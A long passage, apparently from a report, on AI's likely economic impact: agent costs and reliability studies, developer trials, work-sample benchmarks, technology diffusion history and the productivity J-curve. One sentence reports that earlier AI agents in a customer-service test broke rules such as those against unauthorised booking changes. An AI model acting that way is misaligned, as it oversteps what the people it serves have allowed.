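The same model costs 85 percent less than a person for the advertisement and ten times as much for the payments. Raising its success rate from 80 to 95 percent saves only $15 on the advertisement, but it turns a loss on the contract into a substantial saving. A fair comparison also counts people's mistakes. If the person drafting the contract makes a $10,000 error on one contract in a hundred, the human cost rises to $300. The AI's cost at 80 percent rises to $314, because people redo its failures, so the two are nearly equal.

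The price of having a model attempt a task sometimes matters more in practice than it does in these examples. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Udinmwen (2026) says in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some of OpenAI's researchers run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

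### Reliability apart from accuracy

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They and their co-authors tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. In the 165 GAIA tasks, a general assistant browses the web and handles files. In the 26 tasks from τ-bench, an airline's customer-service agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

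Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but the combined reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many still gave different results when the researchers reworded the same request. Recent models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall. On GAIA, though, they were no better than older models at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some were worse. An employer who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs a model that can identify them.

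Part of the flat trend may come from how the researchers score consistency. The score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs gets 1, as does one that fails all five, but one that succeeds in four gets 0.36. A model that goes from never doing a task to doing it most of the time therefore loses points for consistency. This could help explain why small models often looked at least as consistent as large ones. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have also since been overtaken.

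Faulty benchmarks can make AI look less capable than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. All the models scored higher on the remaining tasks, and nearly all looked better at judging their own work, since confidence in a right answer no longer counted against them.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more independently it works. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. A customer-service bot that gets 90 percent of cases right and fails unpredictably on the rest has no such reviewer.

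### What happened when developers used AI

Controlled trials test how people work with a tool, including how they check its output. METR ran one from February to June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints its summary. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers and outside experts had expected it to save substantial time. The developers knew their projects much better than the AI did.

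METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. METR (2026) judged the data unreliable because a growing number of developers declined to take part, as they did not want to work without AI. People who gain most from AI are presumably the least willing to give it up, so the trial probably understates the speed-up. Using the same data, TFD (2026) calculated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI reduced task time by 6 percent across the sample, and by 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. The measured effect had changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within a year, but 6 percent is still small next to the rise in time horizons over the same period, and neither trial covers the models of autumn 2026.

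### Samples of paid work

Another way to make tests more like jobs is to test AI on work that someone paid for. *GDPval* (2025), which Patwardhan and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid occupations, and each takes an expert seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, a specialist in the field ranks two unlabelled files, one by a person and one by a model. By December 2025, Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported a win rate of 70.9 percent against professionals.

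*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave nearly the opposite impression when it came out in October 2025. It tested AI agents on complete projects taken from freelancers, and human judges decided whether the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of the projects. Both tests use real work and human judges, but GDPval asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Index includes architecture, animation, audio and three-dimensional design. A forecast that "AI will do professional work" could refer to either kind of work. GDPval's score also doesn't measure how bad the losing files were, and the table of costs above shows how much that matters.

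Scores on the Index have since risen fast. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent eight months after the launch, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Better models are only part of the reason. The newer ones also had stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 240 projects are worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. By the break-even calculation, a client who tried AI on every project would gain only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than 16.1 percent of $600, about $97 per project. At 2.5 percent, the limit was $15. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit AI would do much better.

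Epoch AI tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average against the standards Epoch expects of employees. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work partly because test designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and partly because companies sometimes train their models for the test.

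AI companies now publish figures on how well AI does their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws on the company's internal use of agents, which Udinmwen reports completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such figures with the benchmark trend and finds that, at 80 percent success, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another index, and the in-house tasks may include some that nobody could do. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate still implies a 50 percent horizon of a few hours for its agents, far below 27 hours.

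### Reliability as part of the capability

People who expect large effects can reasonably reply that reliability is itself a capability, that it is improving, and that a full capability forecast would include it, as Karger and colleagues' definition did. By that standard, an AI that completes one freelance project in six doesn't yet have the capability to do freelance work, and disagreement about when it will is about AI rather than economics.

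METR's figures also suggest how long the wait for higher reliability might be. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels. With *β* at 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, which puts it two doublings behind, or about seven months. The 99 percent horizon is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years. By this estimate, AI would do 27-hour software tasks at 99 percent reliability by late 2028.

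This calculation holds only if the doubling continues and *β* stays constant. It also covers only work that a program can grade, and the evidence from other work is less encouraging. Naam finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon at 80 percent grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

By late 2026 some of the gap had closed. Rabanser and colleagues found that the latest models broke rules, such as those against unauthorised changes to a booking, much less often than earlier ones. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). The gap is probably small now for self-contained software jobs of an hour or two that can be checked automatically, but most of it remains for whole projects that a client or employer must accept.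 In the best published result on the Remote Labor Index, AI completed only one project in six acceptably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave its tasks to those two models and four others, and none met the standard it sets for its employees.

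## How long technologies take to spread

Even a technology that works and pays for itself takes years to reach most of the people who could use it. Economists have measured this delay for tractors, telephones, steel furnaces and dozens of other inventions. People who expect AI to affect the economy slowly rely heavily on these measurements.

### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published curves for the share of corn land in several US states that farmers planted with hybrid seed. The share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling, so each curve looked like a stretched letter S. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the logistic function that economists usually fit to such data:

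share of users at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the speed and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is fastest when half of the eventual users have the technology.

Economists explain the S-shaped curve of adoption in two main ways. Some point to differences between users. A large farm recovers the cost of a new machine sooner than a small one, so large farms buy first and smaller ones follow as the price falls or the machine improves. Others point to learning. People copy neighbours and competitors who have tried the technology, so adoption is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slow again at the end, when few people are left to persuade. If cost holds firms back, cheaper and better AI models should speed up adoption directly. They would have less effect on a firm that is waiting to see how its competitors fare.

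New technologies have usually taken decades to spread. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2013) cites a study by Jovanovic and Lach in which 21 innovations took about 15 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual spread. It also cites Grübler, who studied 265 innovations and found that most took 15 to 30 years.

### Having a technology and using it a lot

The S-curve leaves out how much people use a technology once they have it. A law firm where one partner asks a chatbot a question once a month counts as an AI user just as much as a firm that runs every contract through one. Economists call the number of users the extensive margin and the amount of use per user the intensive margin. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow the logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively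 people use them. A household with a single light bulb in 1910 already had electricity, but household consumption could keep growing for a century.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how much people there use it. When the number of telephones relative to GDP is plotted over time on a logarithmic scale, each country's line has roughly the same shape. The line lies further to the right in countries where telephones arrived later, and lower in countries where people use them less. Comin and Hobijn used the shift to the right to estimate the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They estimated an average lag of 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries over two centuries.

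Newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention. In the 2008 draft of Comin and Hobijn's paper, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after. Fink and colleagues repeated the analysis with 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy, and found an average lag of 41 years.

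| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The average lag of 45 years is the wait before a technology arrives in a country, not the time it then takes to spread there. The average covers rich and poor countries, and the United States and Britain waited far less than the rest. The 15 to 30 years a technology takes to spread from 10 to 90 percent is more relevant to AI's effect on American growth.

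The lag also depends on the starting date and on what researchers count. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years because Fink and colleagues date them from a 1973 General Motors prototype. The two-year lag for 4G is based on the number of people within reach of a network, whether or not they own a 4G phone. The lag for AI could be more than 60 years if counted from the research programmes of the 1950s, or almost zero if counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

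*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how late 139 countries adopted 25 technologies and how intensively they then used them. Over two centuries, adoption lags in poor countries fell towards those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use widened. On average, non-Western countries used a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, even after adjusting for richer countries buying more of everything.

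The income gap between countries widened as their intensity of use diverged. In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of this widening. Late arrival of technologies accounted for much of the gap that opened in the nineteenth century, and low intensity for the gap that opened in the twentieth. If the same holds for AI, the share of firms that use it could get close to its maximum while output barely changes.

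### Why farmers kept their horses

Slow adoption can be a sensible choice. American farmers could buy tractors in 1910, but the number of tractors grew slowly until about 1940. Farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, so most economists who studied the case concluded that farmers had been too slow.

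Manuelli and Seshadri argue that the farmers were right to wait, partly because of wages. Horses require more labour than a tractor, so the savings from switching depend on the wage. Suppose ploughing a field takes ten hours with horses that cost $4 to keep, or five hours with a tractor that costs $6 to own and run. The tractor costs $2 more and saves five hours, so it pays only if the wage is above 40 cents an hour. Real farm wages barely changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

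The quality of the average tractor also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955 by Manuelli and Seshadri's index, while its real price rose only modestly. Buyers who expect improvement have a reason to wait, because next year's better or cheaper model lowers the resale value of this year's.

To test their explanation for the slow spread of tractors, Manuelli and Seshadri modelled a farmer who maximises profit, can rent any input, has no trouble getting credit and has no attachment to horses. Given actual wages, prices and interest rates, the model produced an S-shaped rise in tractors between 1910 and 1960 that closely matches the real one, and it tracked the decline of horses reasonably well. The model can therefore explain the delay without obstacles such as scarce credit or attachment to horses, but this doesn't show that farmers faced none. Other economists attribute part of the delay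 to scarce credit and uncertain crop prices.

A firm that still uses people for a task AI could do may likewise have compared the costs and found people cheaper. If AI pushes down pay in the occupations it enters, keeping people on the work becomes cheaper and AI spreads more slowly, as tractors did when farm wages collapsed in the 1930s. A firm that expects a much better model in six months also has a reason not to rebuild its processes around the current one, although it doesn't have to buy the model outright, as a farmer did with a tractor.

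### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to explain why their four stages move at different speeds. Invention can be very fast, since researchers can test a new model on a benchmark within hours. Innovation is slower, because companies have to turn an unreliable model into a product people can trust. In remarks published by O'Reilly, one of them said this stage was still early, since users expect software to do the same thing every time.

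Adoption takes as long as people need to find out what a product is good for. The last stage of a technology's spread, which Narayanan calls adaptation in his World Bank slides, is the slowest because firms, professions and laws have to change, much as factories had to change to use electric motors. Better models do little to shorten this stage. A hospital that receives a better diagnostic model every month must still run trials, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

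Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors can hurt people. They examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical method, and none used the kind of model behind ChatGPT. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the hospital software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

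Survey evidence partly supports them. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers which tasks they do with generative AI, and found the lowest use in manual work and in tasks that involve dealing directly with people or equipment. Some of that work concerns care or safety, where the researchers think liability may limit use. But Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all US businesses. The survey question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

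In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is like past technologies". A technology with no precedent could also start slowly. The objection is fair, because every S-curve is nearly flat at first. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where it names a particular obstacle, such as a clinical trial, than where it relies on AI's resemblance to earlier technologies.

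### How far AI had spread by late 2026

First use of generative AI has spread very fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, generative AI reached about 44 percent of American workers in a third of the time personal computers took.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on what the survey asks. A Federal Reserve note (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5 to 40 percent. The share of firms that use AI is lower than the share of employees who work at those firms, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that those firms had 32 percent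 of all employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, and that the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week.

The Census Bureau has the longest series on AI use by firms. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 percent of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, and that the share was about 10 percent in late 2025. Those figures cover only AI used in producing goods and services. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, and the share rose to about 18 percent. Kent Applied shows the share on the new question rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau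 and "Super Intelligence"*, puts the share at 40.7 percent among firms with 250 or more employees. He also notes that on October 19 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, because of an executive order, so later figures may not be comparable either.

If every firm will eventually use AI, fitting the logistic curve to the answers to either the old question or the new one gives a speed *b* of about 0.5 a year. AI would then go from 10 to 90 percent of firms in about nine years, compared with the usual 15 to 30, and would pass half of all firms around the end of 2028. But a curve that levels off at half of all firms passes through the same points. The two curves would still differ by only about 2 percentage points in October 2027, so it is hard to infer from the early data where adoption will end.

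Measures of how much people use AI are far lower than measures of whether they use it. The table combines the Harvard figures with a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits* (2026).

| United States | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for anything | 60.8% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
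| Employees who use AI at work | 50% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 13% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.1% | August 2026 | Harvard University |

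The average user spends about 13 percent of working hours with AI (5.3 divided by 40.5), or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, November 2026), similarly found that adoption by firms was growing rapidly but that most used AI only lightly or not at all.

Bick and colleagues call the use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". More than 20 percent of workers use it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent use it in only one occupation in six. Use does not exceed 70 percent for any individual task they asked about. Workers who do nearly the same job differ a great deal in whether they use AI. The same models are available to all of them, so AI's capabilities cannot fully explain the difference.

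They also compared actual use with "exposure scores", other researchers' predictions of where AI would be most useful. Depending on the score, these explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules, while workers with a lot of autonomy often used it more. Bick and colleagues also cite a study of German workers by Lindenlaub and colleagues, who explain such gaps much as Manuelli and Seshadri explain why farmers kept their horses: workers don't adopt AI where people are still more productive than it is, or where it is expensive to use.

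### What economists expected for 2030

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast that AI would assist only 24 percent of work hours in 2030, even in the rapid scenario, where no freelance programmer outperforms it. The limited use they expected helps explain their low growth forecasts.

Yet 24 percent is high compared with the record so far. Reaching it from 5.3 percent in August 2026 would take four years of growth at about 46 percent a year. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the share of hours rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent between late 2024 and spring 2026, or roughly 30 percent a year. At that rate it would reach 15 to 18 percent by 2030. The economists therefore expected rapid progress to speed up diffusion, though by much less than the scenario's AI abilities might suggest.

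The share then fell between May and August. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the May figures from the same series as 45.2 percent of workers and 6.3 percent of hours. With about 3,500 workers in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of nearly 5 points in the share of workers. Summer holidays or a change in who joins the online panel might explain it. The lower reading makes a smooth climb to 24 percent harder to assume, though one reading doesn't establish that use has peaked.

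### Whether deep use will also come faster

Several causes of past delays barely apply to trying AI for the first time. A farmer had to buy a tractor, and motorists needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. People can use AI on phones and computers they already own and instruct it in ordinary language. The comparison with personal computers is therefore less impressive than it looks, because an employer who bought a computer in 1985 had spent thousands of dollars on it, while a worker can count as an AI user after one free question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that access to AI is now instant but argue that building it into work still takes time.

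The American figures so far suggest that hours have risen mainly because more people use AI. Between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, the share of employees who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, according to the FRED Blog. Dividing the share of work hours spent using AI by the share of users suggests that users spent 14.5 percent of their hours on it at the start and 16.1 percent at the end. The increase in users accounts for about three quarters of the growth in hours, and the increase in hours per user accounts for the rest. This is a rough calculation because the two series don't start in the same quarter and new users probably lower the average hours per user.

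Bick and colleagues found that people who have used generative AI for longer use it for more tasks, and that those with one task that suits AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that workers make the effort to learn the tool once, where the benefit is obvious, and can then apply it elsewhere with little extra effort. If so, the light use of 2026 is an early stage, and hours of use should keep rising even without better models. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the people who gain most from AI started earliest and would have used it heavily anyway. To guard against this, the researchers looked at outside influences on whether people use AI at work, and found that these also predicted use at home.

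AI agents that can install and configure themselves might shorten the later stages too. They also make hours of use a poorer measure of depth. When a worker spends ten minutes giving an agent a task that would have taken a person two days, only the ten minutes count as AI use. If firms hand over whole tasks like this, AI could do much more of the work while the share of hours spent using it stays flat or falls. The estimate of hours saved would capture some of this, but it depends on workers guessing how long the task would have taken them. The share of finished work that AI produced would be a better measure, but none of these surveys collects it.

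## What firms had to change before new technology paid

Heavy use of a technology doesn't guarantee a gain from it. Firms have often had to redesign their work first, by spending on new processes, skills, software and buildings. Economists call this spending complementary investment. Their usual example is the electric motor, following a paper that the economic historian Paul David wrote in 1990, when firms were spending heavily on computers with little effect on productivity.

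### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine, which turned long shafts that hung from the ceilings. Belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to History News Network, the floors were stacked around the engine and all the belts ran at the same speed. Machines had to stand where a belt could reach them, even if the next step of the work was at the other end of the building. To alter the shafting in one department, a manager had to stop the whole plant.

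The first central power stations opened in 1881. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories in 1899, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a web summary of David's paper. Many owners who bought motors over the next two decades used them for "group drive". In this system, each motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a group of related machines (David and Wright 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). Owners often added the motors to existing equipment. The old engines and belts stayed in place as idle capital, which lowered measured productivity.

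The large gains came from "unit drive", which gives each machine its own motor. Factories no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts, so builders could make them lighter and single-storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant quickly instead of back and forth. They could also rewire one department while the others kept running.

Owners had good reasons to delay building electric factories. A steam-driven factory that still worked was rarely worth scrapping, so the best electric factories appeared first in industries with booming demand, such as tobacco and fabricated metals, where firms were building anyway. Electricity was expensive until regional utilities cut their rates after 1914. Few architects and engineers knew how to design electric factories, and they learned one site at a time.

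Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. In the same decade manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5 percent a year, after about three decades of growth below 1 percent. TFP growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. In 15 of 17 groups, firms came to need less capital for each unit of output, as one would expect if they were scrapping shafts and building lighter factories.

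David's statistical analysis linked about half of the acceleration to the electric motors each industry had installed. David and Wright give the labour market equal attention. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, kept workers longer and reorganised jobs while they rebuilt their factories.

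Britain electrified later than the United States but faster. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet British manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect schooling was part of the reason, because American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing was replacing them. Latecomers could copy the technology quickly, but it raised their productivity less where the workers and managers it needed were scarce.

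### Why steam took even longer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Steam power did not exceed water power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured steam's effect with growth accounting, which separates the growth due to more capital from the growth due to higher total factor productivity (TFP). The table combines stationary engines and railways. Its costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine engine.

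| Period | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower at the start | Steam's contribution to labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | £33.5 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | £20.4 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | £20.4 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | £13.4 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | £8.0 | 0.21 |

Steam had its largest effect 80 years or more after Watt's patent, and about two thirds of that effect came from railways. The published version of the study, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after the patent.

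Steam power spread slowly mainly because the engines were inefficient. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with 5 pounds. High-pressure engines needed better boilers to run reliably, and Lancashire's textile mills got those only in the 1840s. Until then water power was often cheaper, and an owner who rebuilt a mill around steam would have gained little.

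People who cite steam and electricity together as proof that general-purpose technologies take decades to have large effects are combining two different delays. Steam's history is compatible with large effects soon after a technology becomes cheap and good, so someone who expects AI to improve very quickly can accept it without lowering their forecast. Electrification is harder to reconcile with that forecast, because engineers could see the potential of electric factories by 1900 but firms needed another 20 years to realize it.

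### What firms changed when they bought computers

The best firm-level evidence on complementary investment comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and their colleagues, who studied large American companies in the 1980s and 1990s. With Timothy Bresnahan, they found that firms with more computers also tended to let workers make more decisions, organise them in teams and employ better-educated staff.

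In 2000 Brynjolfsson and Hitt described a medical-products manufacturer that bought computer-controlled machines to switch quickly between products. Its managers also abolished piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. The operators had learned on the old equipment that stopping a machine to change products wasted time, so they kept avoiding it, and half-finished goods piled up. The machines paid off only after the company moved them to a new site with handpicked young workers who didn't know the old routines. Managers then had the factory windows painted black so that competitors couldn't see in.

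According to the same article, a typical enterprise resource planning system, software that runs a company's orders, stock and accounts together, cost about $20 million to start up. Hardware accounted for less than 4 percent of that and software for about 16 percent. Most of the rest paid for consultants, redesigned processes and training. The $20 million excluded much of the time the firm's own managers spent on the project.

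In 2002, they and Shinkyu Yang estimated the value of such assets. Among large firms, each additional dollar of computers was associated with roughly ten dollars of stock-market value, compared with about one for a dollar of ordinary equipment. If computers alone had been worth ten times their price, firms would have bought far more of them. The researchers concluded that investors were mostly valuing the processes and skills that came with the computers. Some of the difference may instead arise because well-run firms both buy more computers and are worth more for unrelated reasons.

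### How the productivity J-curve works

Accountants and the statisticians who compile national accounts mostly treat the cost of redesigning a process as an everyday expense. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) analyzes how this affects measured productivity.

Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a year and make 100 units. One year they spend 10 of those hours building a new process and make 90 units in the remaining 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, but the firm has lost nothing, because it now owns a process worth 10 units that the measure leaves out. The process then lets the staff make 102 units a year in 100 hours.

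| | Units sold | Process built, in units | Hours | Measured productivity | TFP with the process counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Building year | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Every later year | 102 | 0 | 100 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

In the later years labour productivity really is 2 percent higher, because each hour of work has more capital behind it. A statistician who can't observe this capital attributes the extra 2 units to higher TFP, though TFP hasn't changed. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

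For a whole economy, the error is approximately:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ (income share of uncounted assets × growth in the stock of those assets) − (share of output spent on building them × how much faster that spending grows than counted output)

The second part is larger early on, when firms have few such assets and are quickly building more, so measured growth is too low. Once spending levels off, the first part is larger and measured growth is too high. For example, if spending on uncounted assets rises from 2 to 6 percent of output over four years, the second part lowers measured growth by about 1 percentage point a year.

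Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to the United States and found that, at the end of 2017, the level of TFP was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure when they counted the assets that go with computer hardware and software. In a presentation, Syverson (2022) put the gap in 2016 at 12.4 percent for software alone and 3.7 percent for hardware alone. He judged that the first half of the J-curve was over for hardware, where official growth had lately been too high, and might be over for software. The hardware error had taken almost 50 years to accumulate. If the combined 15.9 percent took as long, official figures understated TFP growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year.

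That is a large error by the standards of productivity statistics, but small next to the gap between forecasts of 3 and 30 percent growth. The estimate also depends on share prices, which the researchers use to value the uncounted assets, so a stock-market bubble could be mistaken for a boom in reorganisation.

### What happened in factories that adopted AI

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of reorganisation and AI, uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 American manufacturing plants, with data on AI use from 2017 and 2021. In 2021, 22.8 percent of the plants used AI. This was AI from before ChatGPT, such as cameras that spot defects and programs that predict when a machine will fail.

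In an earlier paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored plants on how much they used AI. Among otherwise similar plants, a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity. In a separate set of about 55,000 firms, those that took up AI between 2012 and 2017 saw their productivity fall by about 2 percent for the same one-standard-deviation difference in use.

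The researchers also tried to isolate AI's causal effect by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers didn't. Plants without that obstacle used more AI, for a reason that the researchers argue has little to do with how well they were run. This method gave a TFP loss of about 44 percent. The estimate applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants in the sample for which expertise decided whether they used AI heavily, and even for them it looks too large to take literally. A manager of a badly run plant might not notice that it lacks expertise, which would exaggerate the loss. But in small single-plant firms, where managers' answers didn't predict AI use, they didn't predict productivity either, which is evidence against this bias.

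In the J-curve arithmetic, the firm loses nothing and only the statistics are wrong, but McElheran and colleagues conclude that most of the early loss here was real. Plants that used AI more held larger stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old lost the most, and the researchers attribute about half of that loss to the plants dropping good management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. Like the operators at the medical-products company, these older plants had more old routines for the new system to disrupt.

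Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster over those four years than other firms in sales, employment and labour productivity. Scoring one standard deviation higher on AI use went with 0.8 percent more employment growth, while employment across the sector shrank by 1.5 percent. The comparison leaves out firms that closed, so it doesn't show whether the average adopter gained overall. The researchers also couldn't date when AI began to pay off.

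There is less evidence on generative AI. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, most executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. In METR's trials, programmers were slower with AI in early 2025 and slightly faster later that year, which resembles a small J-curve. But the models improved between the trials, so the change doesn't show that the programmers had learned to reorganise their work.

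### Telling a J-curve from a failure

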